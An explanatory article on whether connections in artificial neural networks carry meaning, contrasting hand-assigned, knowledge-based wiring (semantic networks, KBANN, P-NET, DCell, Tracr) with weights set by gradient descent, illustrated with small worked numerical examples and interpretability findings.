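# Meaning-based connections and learned weights in neural networks

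## What a connection is in a neural network

An artificial neural network is a mathematical function that turns one list of numbers into another. For example, it might turn the brightness values of a photograph into a score for each thing the photograph might show. It consists of many small units called neurons, joined by connections that carry numbers from one neuron to the next. In the 1950s and 1960s, Frank Rosenblatt drew on earlier work by Warren McCulloch and Walter Pitts to develop a type of artificial neuron called the perceptron. The networks behind current image classifiers and language models follow the same basic plan on a much larger scale.

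Nobody draws the connections in an ordinary neural network to join related ideas, though the word "connection" can suggest a concept map, where a line joins "dog" and "bark" because they belong together.

### Neurons, weights and layers

A neuron multiplies each of its input numbers by a weight, adds the results together with a constant called the bias, and passes the total through a simple function. The output is the neuron's activation. The most common choice of function is the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, which leaves positive totals unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero.

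Suppose neurons A and B both feed neuron C. The connection from A has a weight of 3, the connection from B has a weight of −4, and C has a bias of 1. On some input, A has an activation of 2 and B has an activation of 1. C's total is then 2 × 3 + 1 × (−4) + 1 = 3, and since 3 is positive, C's activation is 3. On another input, A's activation is still 2 but B's is 3. The total is then 6 − 12 + 1 = −5, which is negative, so C's activation is 0. The weights are the same for both inputs, and only the activations change. A positive weight lets one neuron excite another, a negative weight lets it inhibit the other, and a weight of zero is equivalent to no connection.

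A and B are in one layer and C is in the next. A network is a stack of such layers, and those between the input and output layers are called hidden layers.

### What the designer fixes and what training sets

Somebody or something has to choose the 3 and the −4, and for a small enough problem a person can do it. The online textbook *Neural Networks and Deep Learning*, in *Using neural nets to recognize handwritten digits*, gives the example of a cheese lover deciding whether to go to a festival. Good weather gets a weight of 6, while a partner's willingness to come and nearby public transport get 2 each. The perceptron outputs 1 ("go") if the total exceeds a threshold of 5, and 0 otherwise. Every connection has a meaning because the textbook's author gave it one.

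Nobody knows how to do this for handwriting, let alone for language. There the designer chooses only the architecture, which is the number of layers, the number of neurons in each, and which neurons feed which. In a fully connected layer, every neuron feeds every neuron of the next layer. *Multilayer Perceptrons*, a chapter of the textbook *Dive into Deep Learning*, builds a network of this type that sorts small pictures of clothing into ten categories. Each picture has 784 pixels and the one hidden layer has 256 neurons, which makes 200,704 connections into the hidden layer and another 2,560 out of it. The designer created all of these connections by choosing 256 hidden neurons, and did not design any of them to stand for a sleeve or a collar.

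Other architectures leave out some connections. In a convolutional network, a common design for images, each neuron receives input only from a small patch of the previous layer, such as five positions by five. This design assumes that nearby parts of an image are related, whatever those parts depict.

Training then sets the strengths by reducing the loss, a measure of how wrong the network's output is. Suppose C should have output 4 on the first input above, where it output 3. If the loss is the square of the error, it is 1. Raising the weight from A from 3 to 3.1 makes C output 3.2, and the loss falls to 0.64. Training makes small changes like this to all the weights at once, over many examples, each time in the direction that lowers the loss. This procedure depends on small changes in a weight having small effects. A tiny change in a weight can switch a perceptron's output from 0 to 1,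 so modern networks use neurons with graded outputs.

The initial weights carry no meaning either, because they are random numbers. *Dive into Deep Learning* explains in *Numerical Stability and Initialization* why they need to be random. If every weight in a layer started with the same value, every hidden neuron would compute the same thing and receive the same correction, so the neurons would stay identical and a layer of 256 could do no more than a single neuron. In the chapter's test on a layer of 16 neurons, the corrections for all 16 were identical with equal starting weights and differed with random ones. The hidden neurons in a layer are therefore interchangeable before training, and whether a particular one ends up responding to curves or to fur depends partly on the random starting weights.

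### From a network to a weight graph

A network's weight graph shows each neuron as a point and each connection as an arrow labeled with its weight. *Query Languages for Machine-Learning Models* (2026) formally defines a simple network as a graph of this kind, with a bias on every point and no path of arrows that leads back to its starting point. The graph and the activation function are enough to run the network.

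*Visualizing Weights* (Voss et al., 2021) points out that such a complete diagram is unusual. Neuroscientists work for years to map which neurons in a brain connect to which, and the map still does not show how strong each connection is or whether it excites or inhibits. For an artificial network, all of this information is readily available, but it is very hard to use. The paper compares the weights to a compiled computer program, which a machine can run but a person can barely read. A reader can learn almost nothing from a weight of 0.7 between two neurons without knowing what each neuron responds to.

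Which connections are strong depends on how strength is measured. *Uncertainty of Network Topology with Applications to Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) distinguishes a static graph, which uses only the size of each weight, from an activation graph, which multiplies each weight by the activation that passes along it on a given input. In the three-neuron example, B's connection to C is stronger than A's in the static graph, 4 against 3. In the activation graph, A's connection is stronger on the first input, 6 against 4, and B's is stronger on the second, 12 against 6.

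A neuron can also have no effect on another even when every connection on the paths between them is strong. For example, a neuron might feed two others with a weight of 5 each, and those two might feed a fourth neuron with weights of 5 and −5. As long as both middle neurons are active, the contributions cancel and the first neuron has no effect on the last. *Unifying Dynamical Systems and Graph Theory to Mechanistically Understand Computation* (2026) argues more generally that one can recover what a network computes from its graph by counting paths of several steps, but that this information is not apparent from the raw weights alone.

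### The residual stream

The transformer, the architecture behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, makes it less obvious what counts as a connection. A transformer splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and keeps a long list of numbers for each token. Every layer takes its input from that list and adds its output back into it. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call the running total the residual stream. After two layers it is simply

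stream = starting values for the token + output of layer 1 + output of layer 2

and so on up the stack. The stream does no computing of its own. It is a shared channel.

In a plain stack of layers, a neuron in layer 20 receives input from layer 19 and nowhere else. In a transformer it takes input from a sum that still contains whatever layer 3 added, so a neuron in layer 3 can affect it directly although the design includes no weight for that pair. Elhage and colleagues show how to calculate the missing number, which they call a virtual weight, by multiplying the weights through which the earlier unit adds to the stream by those through which the later unit takes from it. Shrink the stream to two numbers for illustration. If the earlier neuron adds 2 to the first and −1 to the second for each unit of its activation, and the later neuron multiplies the first by 3 and the second by 4, the virtual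 weight between them is 2 × 3 + (−1) × 4 = 2. (This leaves aside a rescaling step that most transformers apply before each layer.)

A weight graph of a transformer can therefore include an arrow from almost any neuron to any later one. These connections all share the stream's dimensions, which are far fewer than the neurons. Each layer typically contains four times as many neurons as the stream has dimensions, and by Elhage and colleagues' count, the layers before the midpoint of a 50-layer transformer contain about 100 neurons for every dimension of the stream.

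### Features, circuits and ablation

A neuron can respond to several unrelated things. *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) describes a neuron in InceptionV1, a convolutional network for recognising images, that responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs. Olah and colleagues looked for a subtle property that these shared and found none. The neuron responds to whiskers and eyes, to furry legs, and separately to shiny car fronts. Such neurons are called polysemantic, and they make the weight graph hard for people to interpret. If a neuron with five unrelated meanings feeds another with five, the single weight between them stands for 25 possible relations, which nobody can consider one at a time.

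For this reason, researchers often study features instead of individual neurons. A feature is a property of the input that the network represents, such as the presence of a curve or of French text. It often corresponds to a direction, a fixed weighted combination of many neurons. If neuron A is at 2 and neuron B is at 1, a feature that combines 0.6 of A with 0.8 of B has an activation of 2. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on the inner workings of networks, adds a causal condition. The feature's activation should correlate with the concept, and strengthening or suppressing the feature should also change the behaviour associated with it.

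A circuit is a set of units (neurons or features) and the connections between them that together carry out an identifiable computation. Olah and colleagues found a circuit in InceptionV1 that ends in a neuron that detects cars. The neuron's weights from the previous layer give it a high activation when windows appear in the upper part of its patch of the image and wheels appear in the lower part.

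The standard way to test a claim about a unit or a connection is ablation, which means removing it or fixing its value and seeing how the output changes. In the three-neuron example, the target output is 4. Cutting the connection from B makes C output 7, which raises the loss from 1 to 9. Cutting the connection from A instead makes C output 0, for a loss of 16. Both connections therefore help on that input, but one input is little evidence of their overall effect. *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* applies the same test to single virtual weights in a small transformer. It reports that a typical weight helps on some tokens and hurts on others, and that it takes a great deal of text to establish whether the weight helps or hurts overall.

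### Four senses of "meaningful"

Someone who asks whether a connection is meaningful may have any of four things in mind.

A designer may have assigned the weight. The festival-goer's weight of 6 on weather is meaningful because a person decided that weather should count for more than company.

A connection may join units with related meanings, as when it links a wheel detector to a car detector. Two units have related meanings if the things they respond to are related, whether or not anyone intended the connection.

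A connection may make sense as a step of computation, meaning that a person can explain what it contributes to the output. Ablating the connection can provide evidence against that explanation.

A connection may also have a role because it belongs to a group with a distinct function. For example, if one set of neurons handles dogs and very little else, a connection inside that set has a role in handling dogs, even if no one could say what that weight does.

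These properties are easy to confuse because they often occur together, but a connection can have one without the others. For example, the car detector in InceptionV1 has incoming connections from windows and wheels, which join related things and also make sense as steps in detecting a car. Its outgoing connections are different. Olah and colleagues found that the next layer has no equally clean car detector, and that the car neuron instead feeds a number of neurons that mostly respond to dogs. Their explanation is superposition, in which a network stores more features than it has neurons by letting features share neurons. Later layers can still tell cars from dogs as long as the two don't appear in the same place, and the network saves neurons. If they are right, the connection from the car neuron to a dog neuron is meaningful only as a step of computation. No designer chose it, cars are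 unrelated to dogs, and it leads out of the car circuit into neurons that mostly respond to something else.

The festival perceptron is the opposite case. Removing the connection from the partner's willingness to come would never change the decision, even though a person assigned that connection and the partner's willingness is plainly relevant to whether to go. Good weather alone gives 6, which exceeds the threshold of 5, and without good weather the other two inputs add up to only 4.

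In an ordinary neural network, the architecture determines which connections exist, mostly by rules that ignore meaning, and training adjusts their strengths to lower the loss. Related meaning is therefore not why neurons are connected. Barez and colleagues write that "we specify how models learn, but not what they learn." If related units have strong connections, that is a by-product of training, and researchers have to examine the trained network to find it.

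People draw different conclusions from this. Some think designers should assign connections by meaning, so that a person can read the network from the outset. Others hold that trained weights record only what reduced the error. Olah and colleagues argue that readable connections form between neurons without such design, and that one can read algorithms off the weights. A fourth group agrees that trained networks can be read, but looks for meaning in combinations of neurons and weights because single neurons are often polysemantic. Some researchers would rather change the training, so that a network finishes with few enough connections for a person to follow.

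## The case for assigning connections by meaning

A designer who wants a readable network can decide in advance what each unit stands for, and connect two units only if the things they stand for are related. The festival perceptron is a network of this kind with three connections. A person can read such a network before it has processed any input. It has fewer weights to set, so it should need less data. Each connection corresponds to a statement about the world, such as "this gene takes part in cell division", so an expert can check it without knowing anything about neural networks.

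### Semantic networks

The oldest networks of this kind did no learning. In the 1960s the computer scientist Ross Quillian wanted a program that could understand language. According to Davies's (1998) summary of Quillian's 1968 chapter on semantic memory, the program's first intended task was to compare and contrast the meanings of two English words. Quillian designed a semantic network, a graph with a node for each concept and labeled links for the relations between them. The psychologist Allan Collins thought human memory might work the same way, and he and Quillian published a test of the idea in 1969.

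In Collins and Quillian's network, the canary node has an "is a" link to bird, and bird has an "is a" link to animal. Other links attach properties: a canary can sing, a bird can fly, an animal has skin. Collins and Quillian stored each property once, at the most general concept it applies to, so no link joins canary to skin. To check the sentence "a canary has skin", the search starts at canary and moves up through bird to animal, where it finds the property that canary inherits. Exceptions are stored at the specific node. The ostrich node has the property "cannot fly", so a search for whether an ostrich can fly stops there before it reaches the general rule about birds.

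Inheritance lets a network answer questions whose answers nobody entered. Murphy, Hampton and Milovanovic (2012), in *Semantic Memory Redux*, imagine a friend who has a muffelet, a new kind of dog. With one link from muffelet to dog, a network can infer that a muffelet has four legs, breathes and probably barks.

If people's memories work like this, each step up the hierarchy should take time. Confirming "a canary can sing" needs no steps, "a canary can fly" needs one and "a canary has skin" needs two, so people should take longest to confirm the last. The first results fit this prediction. According to Baylor University's *Lab 8. Semantic Memory and Lexical Decisions*, each extra level added about 75 milliseconds.

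Later findings fit the theory less well. Langston notes in *Cognitive Psychology, Notes 8* that people confirm "a robin is a bird" faster than "a chicken is a bird", although robin and chicken are both one link away from bird. Other researchers often failed to find the delay per level. Familiar words also make the theory hard to test, because someone may have memorized "whales are mammals" as a separate fact and not need to search for it.

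Murphy and colleagues therefore taught people invented categories. In one experiment the hierarchy was implicit in the features of colored shapes, in a second it consisted of nested types of artificial bugs, and in a third people learned a tree of new categories explicitly. The predicted delay appeared only in a fourth experiment, where people learned the hierarchy as pairs of made-up names. The researchers conclude that people can store and search a hierarchy but find this difficult and avoid it when they can. The results fit better with a rival theory in which people compare the features of two concepts instead of following "is a" links.

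The experiments cast doubt on whether memory works by following the links from canary to bird and from bird to animal, but not on whether those links are true. Anyone who wires a network from true statements faces the same problem, because the system may work some other way even if the statements are correct.

In 1975 Collins and Elizabeth Loftus loosened the theory. In their version, called spreading activation, an active concept activates its neighbors, and the effect weakens with distance. Programs commonly multiply a node's activation by the weight of the link and by a decay factor, then add the result to the neighbor's activation. If "doctor" has an activation of 1, its link to "nurse" has a weight of 0.8 and the decay factor is 0.5, "nurse" receives 0.4. If "nurse" is linked to "hospital" with a weight of 0.5, that route adds 0.1 to the activation of "hospital".

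Assigning connections by meaning fits an effect known as priming. In Baylor University's example, people take about 600 milliseconds to decide that "nurse" is a word, and about 550 if they have just read "doctor". Anderson (1983) wrote that a node with many links sends less activation down each of them, which slows retrieval.

The arithmetic is nearly the same as in an ordinary neuron. But unlike a trained weight, the 0.8 between "doctor" and "nurse" represents how closely the two concepts are related, and the link exists only because they are related.

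### Units for letters and words

James McClelland and David Rumelhart's interactive activation model of 1981 used neuron-like units with assigned meanings to explain how people read printed words. One level of units stands for the strokes that make up letters, the next for letters in each position, and the top level for four-letter words. The links between letters and words follow spelling, so a unit for T in first position excites the unit for TAKE and inhibits the unit for CARE. Word units inhibit one another, since a printed word can be only one of them, and an active word unit sends activation back to the units for its letters. McClelland and Rumelhart set the strengths by hand, with one value for each type of link, and the model did not learn.

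The model reproduced the finding that people identify a briefly flashed letter more accurately inside a word than on its own. In the model, feedback from the word unit strengthens the letter. Although nobody built in a rule about non-words, feedback also helps with letters in a pronounceable non-word such as MAVE, because HAVE, SAVE and GAVE all become partly active and support the letters they share with it. Every unit is labeled, so a person can trace the effect link by link, which is the best argument for assigned connections in this early work. However, someone has to supply a unit for every word, and the links can only be as good as the designers' understanding of reading.

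### Rules that training can correct

Knowledge-Based Artificial Neural Networks, or KBANN, used the designer's knowledge only as a starting point. Geoffrey Towell and Jude Shavlik, its main developers, turned experts' rules, which could be incomplete or partly wrong, into a network whose connections matched the structure of the rules, and then trained the network on examples.

Suppose C is true if A and B are true, unless D is true. A designer can encode this rule by giving unit C a weight of 4 from A, 4 from B and −4 from D, with a bias of −6. When A and B are on and D is off, the total is 4 + 4 − 6 = 2. With A alone it is −2, and with all three it is 4 + 4 − 4 − 6 = −2. The total is positive only when the rule's conditions are met, so the network applies the rule before any training. If D hardly matters in the examples, training can then shrink the −4 toward zero.

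After training, the weights no longer match the original rules, because a connection can lose its assigned meaning as its weight changes. Towell and Shavlik's *Interpretation of Artificial Neural Networks* therefore presents a method for extracting readable rules from the trained network. On problems from molecular biology, the extracted rules closely reproduced the network's accuracy and were better than those from a system that revised the original rules directly, without a network.

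### Networks wired like a cell

This approach has gone furthest in biology, because biologists have already recorded many relations. Databases such as Reactome, KEGG and the Gene Ontology list which genes take part in which pathways (groups of genes or their products that work together on a task) and which pathways belong to larger processes.

A designer can copy such a hierarchy into a network. As *Strategies to include prior knowledge in omics analysis with deep neural networks* explains, training may adjust the weight between two units if the database lists one as a child of the other, and otherwise the weight stays fixed at zero. In practice, the designer multiplies the weights by a mask of ones and zeros. Suppose the weights from three genes to a pathway are 0.9, −0.4 and 1.2 before masking, and the database assigns only the first and third genes to that pathway. The mask is then 1,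 0, 1, and the weights in use are 0.9, 0 and 1.2. Training still determines how strong each permitted connection is and whether it excites or inhibits.

DCell, a model of a yeast cell, was an early example. Ma, Yu and colleagues (2018), in *Using deep learning to model the hierarchical structure and function of a cell*, structured it according to the cell's hierarchy of 2,526 subsystems. It takes a genotype, such as one with certain genes deleted, and predicts how well the yeast will grow. Ideker (2018), in *Developing the D-Cell*, reports that after training on several million genotypes, its predictions were nearly as accurate as laboratory observations. A review, *Incorporating biological structure into machine learning models in biomedicine*, reports that it performed about as well as an unconstrained network. If a deletion produces high outputs in the units for one subsystem, a biologist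 can infer that the deletion strongly affects that subsystem. On this evidence, the designers made the network easier to interpret without making it less accurate.

P-NET, introduced in *Biologically informed deep neural network for prostate cancer discovery* (Elmarakeby, Hwang and colleagues, 2021), predicts whether a prostate cancer is primary or metastatic. It gives each gene three inputs, for mutations, extra copies and deletions, and connects the genes to five layers of increasingly general pathways from Reactome. The network has about 71,000 weights, while a fully connected network with the same units would have more than 270 million.

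Elmarakeby and colleagues had data from 1,013 tumors. P-NET reached an AUC of 0.93, meaning it gives a randomly chosen metastatic tumor a higher score than a randomly chosen primary one 93% of the time (guessing would give 0.5). It did better than logistic regression, decision trees and support vector machines. On two outside sets of patients, it correctly classified 73% of the primary tumors and 80% of the metastatic ones. The researchers also compared P-NET with a fully connected network that had the same number of weights, training both on between 100 and 811 tumors. P-NET had higher average performance at every size, and the gap was statistically significant up to 500 tumors. This comparison is the main evidence that assigned connections reduce the amount of training data a network needs.

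The assigned meanings also led to an experiment. Elmarakeby and colleagues scored every unit by its contribution to the prediction. Well-known cancer genes such as AR and TP53 ranked near the top, as did MDM4, which was less expected. When the team disabled MDM4 in four types of prostate cancer cell, viability fell by about 50 to 80% after 12 days. Most interpretations of neural networks have weaker support than this. The experiment shows that MDM4 matters to these cells, but not that the pathway wiring was needed to find it.

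Not every result favors the approach. DeepGO, which predicts protein function, also took its structure from the Gene Ontology, but *Incorporating biological structure into machine learning models in biomedicine* reports that DeepGO's developers later outperformed it with a network that ignored the ontology. Elmarakeby and colleagues acknowledge that P-NET depends on the quality of the database used to build it.

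### Random wiring as a control

P-NET's connections follow biology, and each of its units has far fewer connections than a unit in a fully connected network. The smaller number of connections alone could explain P-NET's gain, because a sparse network is less able to memorize chance patterns in a small data set. Comparing P-NET with a network that has the same number of connections, but between randomly chosen units, would separate the two effects.

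Caranzano, Pancotti and colleagues (2025), in *Sparsity is All You Need*, compared 15 published models that use pathway knowledge, including P-NET, with randomized versions. Most of the models put that knowledge into their connections, and for these the researchers replaced the connections with random ones while keeping the number per neuron the same. Across 20 splits of the data, none of the biological versions did significantly better than its randomized version, and the randomized versions of MPVNN, DeepKEGG and PathDNN did significantly better than the originals.

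| Model | Prediction | Measure | Pathway wiring | Random wiring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P-NET | State of prostate cancer | AUC | 0.899 | 0.887 to 0.896 (three versions) |
| PINNet | Alzheimer's disease | AUC | 0.974 | 0.974 |
| PathGNN | Long-term survival | AUC | 0.693 | 0.687 |
| DeepKEGG | Cancer recurrence | AUC | 0.892 | 0.897 |
| PathDNN | Drug sensitivity | R² (share of variation explained) | 0.801 | 0.806 |
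| MPVNN | Survival | C index (similar to AUC) | 0.632 | 0.645 |

The differences are tiny in both directions, so the three cases where random networks did better matter less than the absence of any clear advantage for the biological ones. To rule out a lucky randomization, Caranzano and colleagues tried 30 different ones on five of the models and got the same result. They also varied the share of connections they removed, from 60% to 99%. The density implied by the pathways was never significantly better than the best alternative, and for two of the five models it was significantly worse.

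*Large sample size and nonlinear sparse models outline epistatic effects*, an independent study of inflammatory bowel disease, also found that connections from KEGG did not outperform the same number of random ones. The database is part of the problem, since only a third of the genes in that study had a link to any KEGG pathway. Caranzano and colleagues add that databases describe pathways as fixed, while real ones change with disease and the state of the cell. Better databases could still change the result, and the researchers suggest testing simpler organisms such as bacteria. For now, the reduced need for data seems to come from having few connections, which a designer can arrange without assigning them any meaning.

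### Whether the explanations survive

Readability is one reason a designer might prefer biological wiring even when accuracy is equal, but random networks also did better on this than one might expect. Among the 100 inputs that contributed most to DeepKEGG's predictions, Caranzano and colleagues found 21 with known links to tumors in the biological version and 20 in the random one. Both the biological and random versions of PINNet assigned significantly more importance to known Alzheimer's genes than to others.

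These tests concern genes, though, and a gene keeps its name however the network is wired. The distinctive appeal of P-NET and DCell is that their hidden units have names too. In a randomly wired copy, the unit that stood for the cell cycle receives input from an arbitrary set of genes, so its label no longer means anything. The remaining question is whether the labels in the biological version describe what the units do.

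In *Reliable interpretability of biology-inspired deep neural networks*, Esser-Skala and Fortelny (2023) retrained P-NET 50 times, changing only the random starting weights. Accuracy was about the same every time. Many units kept similar importance scores, but a substantial number did not. In two of the pathway layers, the most important unit in the published network ranked second across the retrained ones. For DTox, another model with connections based on biology, some pairs of runs produced nearly opposite scores, with a correlation of −0.98.

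They then shuffled the labels, so that the data no longer showed which tumors were metastatic. P-NET's accuracy fell to chance, but its units still received consistent importance scores, which had a correlation of 0.48 with the scores from the real data. Units that many others can reach through the wiring tend to look important whatever the network has learned. Some apparent discoveries about cancer therefore reflect the structure of the Reactome database.

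Esser-Skala and Fortelny propose correcting the scores by subtracting those obtained in the shuffled runs. AR and MDM4 remain important after this correction, which fits the laboratory result for MDM4, but TP53, one of the best-known cancer genes, drops below its background score. The correction also makes the explanations more specific. P-NET models for four different cancers produced similar rankings before it, with correlations of 0.55 to 0.83, and afterwards the correlations ranged from −0.02 to 0.47. Explanations from biological wiring can therefore be reliable, but only after checks that researchers have mostly skipped. Of 25 such models that Esser-Skala and Fortelny reviewed, only one had been trained repeatedly and only one had been compared with shuffled labels.

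### Compiling a program into weights

The doubts about P-NET's labels arise because training sets the weights, so a unit named after a pathway need not behave like that pathway. Tracr, a tool from Google DeepMind, avoids this problem by not using training (Lindner, Kramár and colleagues, 2023). It is a compiler that translates programs written in RASP, a small language whose operations mirror the parts of a transformer, into transformer weights.

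One example program computes, at each position in a text, the fraction of tokens so far that are the letter x. For the input "xacx", the program marks each x with 1 and every other token with 0, giving 1, 0, 0, 1. It then averages the marks up to and including each position, giving 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/2.

Tracr represents this program as a graph with a node for each operation and works out all the values each variable can take. It then turns each operation into a ready-made block of weights. Marking each x involves one token at a time, so it becomes a layer of neurons that acts as a lookup table. Averaging combines several tokens, so it becomes an attention head, the part of a transformer that moves information from one token to another. Finally, Tracr arranges the blocks in order and reserves separate dimensions of the residual stream for each variable. Of the finished model's 14 stream dimensions,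 twelve hold the input, one holds the marks and one holds the answer. A person can name every dimension and explain what each weight contributes, because the program determined it.

Researchers who interpret a compiled model can check their findings against the program it was compiled from, whereas they normally have no known answer to check against. Lindner and colleagues note that others have already used Tracr to test a method for finding circuits automatically. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) describes later collections for this purpose, including one of 121 RASP programs that GPT-4 wrote.

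Lindner and colleagues also trained a single extra matrix to compress the stream into fewer dimensions, keeping the compiled weights fixed. The x-counting model worked essentially as well with 6 dimensions as with 14. At 8 dimensions, the variables the task needs mostly kept separate dimensions, the unneeded letters disappeared, and other variables shared dimensions in superposition.

For a model that sorts numbers, however, the compressed version was almost perfectly accurate, but its layers' outputs had an average similarity of only about 0.8 to the original's, where 1 would mean that they pointed the same way. The original stored each number's target position as a separate on/off value for each possible position, while the compressed version seems to have stored it as a single quantity. Training just one matrix made the program an inaccurate description of the model.

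Without training, someone has to supply everything the network needs to know. The sorting program takes four lines of RASP. To build DCell, according to UC San Diego, Ideker's team gathered what biologists already knew about the cell and arranged it into a hierarchy. Nobody has a comparable account of how to hold a conversation or summarize a contract, and Lindner and colleagues expect that no one will ever compile a full language model with Tracr.

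## The case that weights record only what reduced the error

When nobody can write a network's weights by hand, training has to set them, and training never compares what two neurons stand for. People who doubt that connections carry meaning start from this fact.

### How training sets a weight

Take a single weight, which joins a sending neuron to a receiving one. If the sender's activation is 2, raising the weight by 0.01 raises the receiver's total by 0.02. If the sender's activation is 0, changing the weight has no effect. How much a higher total helps depends on the receiver's error signal, which is the amount the loss would fall for each unit added to the receiver's total. The product of the sender's activation and the receiver's error signal is therefore the amount the loss would fall for each unit added to the weight. Gradient descent, the standard training method, changes every weight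 in proportion to that product:

change in weight = learning rate × sender's activation × receiver's error signal, summed over the examples

The learning rate is a small constant that keeps each step short. Some programs add up the products over all the examples before changing the weights, and others change them after each example.

In the three-neuron example, A has an activation of 2, B has an activation of 1, and C outputs 3 when it should output 4. If the loss is half the squared error, C's error signal is 4 − 3 = 1. With a learning rate of 0.05, the weight from A rises by 0.05 × 2 × 1 = 0.1, from 3 to 3.1. The weight from B rises by half as much, from −4 to −3.95, because B is half as active.

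C is an output neuron, so the training data contain a target for it. Hidden neurons have no targets, so they get their error signals through a method called backpropagation. It dates from the 1970s, but few people saw its importance until *Learning representations by back-propagating errors* (Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams, 1986) showed what it could do. The error signal travels backwards along the same connections. If A and B are hidden neurons that feed only C, the error signal for each is C's error signal times the weight connecting it to C. A's is 1 × 3 = 3, and B's is 1 × (−4) = −4, so the loss would fall if B's total were lower. (Each figure also includes the slope of the neuron's own activation function, which is 1 for a ReLU with a positive total.) If a neuron feeds several others, its error signal is the sum of these products.

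None of these quantities refers to meaning. If A responds to wheels and C to cars, the rule treats the weight between them the same way as one between a wheel detector and a dog detector. The same few lines of code train a network on tumors or on handwriting. Meaning can affect the weights only through the activations, which reflect what tends to occur together in the examples.

### Hebb's rule

An older learning rule comes closer to the idea that related things should be connected. The psychologist Donald Hebb proposed in 1949 that when one neuron takes part in firing another, the connection between them grows stronger. The usual formula is

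change in weight = learning rate × sender's activation × receiver's activation

Hebb's rule differs from gradient descent only in the last term, where it uses the receiver's activation instead of its error signal. It therefore strengthens a connection between two active neurons whether or not the network's answer was right, while gradient descent leaves the connection unchanged once the error is zero, even if both neurons are highly active.

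If activations vary around zero, Hebb's rule produces weights proportional to the correlation between the two units, so each weight could be interpreted as a measure of how often two things go together. But *Learning in PDP Models*, a textbook chapter on early neural networks, gives a small example where such weights fail. A network with four inputs and one output has to learn the right output for four patterns. Three of the inputs are uncorrelated with the output, so Hebb's rule leaves their weights at zero. Only the fourth input affects the output, and it is on in the first three patterns, so the network gives all three the same answer, which is wrong for one of them. A different set of weights solves the problem, and error correction comes very close to it after 20 passes through the patterns. James McClelland, who helped build the interactive activation model of reading, concludes in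 *How Far Can You Go with Hebbian Learning* that Hebbian learning can lead in the wrong direction and needs some form of control.

### A dog, a wolf and a negative weight

A network with three inputs shows how far a weight that reduces error can depart from the meaning of its input. The inputs are "has fur", "barks" and "howls", and the output should be 1 for a dog and 0 for a wolf. The training data contains one dog, which has fur and barks (1, 1, 0), and one wolf, which has fur and howls (1, 0, 1). The output is the weighted sum of the inputs, with no bias. The weights start at zero, and the learning rate is 0.1.

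The network first outputs 0 for the dog, an error of 1. The weight on each active input increases by 0.1 × 1 × 1 = 0.1, so the weights become (0.10, 0.10, 0). For the wolf, the network now outputs 0.1 instead of 0, an error of −0.1. The weights on the two active inputs, fur and howls, each decrease by 0.01.

| Stage | Fur | Barks | Howls | Output for dog | Output for wolf |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
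| Start | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| After one pass | 0.09 | 0.10 | −0.01 | 0.19 | 0.08 |
| After two passes | 0.155 | 0.181 | −0.026 | 0.336 | 0.129 |
| After many passes | 1/3 | 2/3 | −1/3 | 1 | 0 |

Dogs howl, so anyone drawing a semantic network would probably connect howling to "dog". Training gives that connection a negative weight because the only animal that howls in these data is the wolf. The weight helps the network compute the right answer, since fur adds 1/3 for both animals and howling subtracts it for the wolf, but we can learn little from it about how howling relates to dogs in general.

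Adding a husky that has fur, barks and howls, with a target of 1, leaves (0, 1, 0) as the only set of weights that gives the right answer for all three animals. The weight on howling moves from −1/3 to 0, though the meanings of "howls" and "dog" have not changed.

Hebb's rule does no better here. With the output set to its target, training on the dog strengthens the weights from fur and barks equally, and training on the wolf changes nothing, so the output for the wolf is always half the output for the dog. Representing an absent property as −1 instead of 0 would fix this case, but the four-pattern problem already uses such values.

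A weight also depends on how well the other inputs predict the output. In another example from *Learning in PDP Models*, three inputs each predict the output perfectly, and error correction gives each a weight of 1/3. If only one of them predicts the output, it gets a weight of 1, even though its own relation to the output is the same in both cases.

The size of a weight also doesn't always show how useful it is, because some of it can be left over from the random start. Suppose the dog and wolf network starts at (−0.5, 0.5, 0.5) instead of zero. Training then ends at (−1/6, 7/6, 1/6), which gives the same correct answers for both animals but with a positive weight on howling. Rumelhart and two colleagues, who helped make the training method famous, reduced such leftovers by shrinking every weight by 0.2% after each change, a technique called weight decay. Weights that don't help reduce the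 error fade away, while a useful weight settles where the pull from the error balances the shrinkage. They wrote that its final size "indicates its usefulness in reducing the error", which is almost exactly the sceptical view.

### Different weights, same function

Swapping two neurons in the same hidden layer of a trained network, along with their incoming and outgoing weights, does not change what the network computes. *Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces* (Zhao, Walters and Yu, 2025) surveys this and many other changes that preserve a network's function. A layer of n neurons has n! orderings (n × (n − 1) × … × 1), and according to *Interfaces and Modules* (2026), the number of equivalent arrangements of a network with several hidden layers is at least the product of its layers' orderings. For the clothing classifier with 256 hidden neurons, this number has 507 digits.

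This objection to readable wiring is weaker than the number makes it seem. A neuron's position has no meaning, so neuron 17 in one network need not correspond to neuron 17 in another. But when a neuron moves, its connections move with it, and the weight graph keeps the same shape. *Beyond Structural Symmetries* (2026) also notes that residual connections and sparse wiring can both break the symmetry. If the designer permits a different set of connections for every hidden neuron, as may happen when the connections come from a pathway database, no two hidden neurons can trade places.

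Other changes do more to undermine the idea that individual weights have meaning, because they alter the weights themselves. In a ReLU network, multiplying a neuron's bias and incoming weights by 10 and dividing its outgoing weights by 10 leaves the output unchanged. If A is a hidden neuron, its weight of 3 into C could just as well be 0.3. An attention head in a transformer allows even more such changes. It compares tokens using a query matrix and a key matrix, and Zhao and colleagues show that any invertible matrix can transform one of them if the other changes to compensate. The comparison depends only on the product of the two, so a single number inside either matrix has no fixed meaning.

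Theiss, Saxe and colleagues (2026), in *Parameter Symmetries Determine Representational Geometry in Overparameterized Nonlinear Networks*, asked how much this freedom affects a network's internal activity. They compared networks by checking which pairs of inputs produced similar patterns of hidden activations. One test task was XOR, where the output is 1 if exactly one of two inputs is on. Two hidden neurons are enough to solve it, and training from random starting weights produced six different solutions. These fell into two families, whose patterns of similarity were almost uncorrelated.

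Even networks that compute exactly the same function can differ this much if they have spare neurons. One can split a neuron into two copies and divide its outgoing weight between them, or add a neuron whose outgoing weight is zero. The added neuron may respond clearly to something in the input and still contribute nothing to the output, so someone who reads only activations or incoming weights could think it important.

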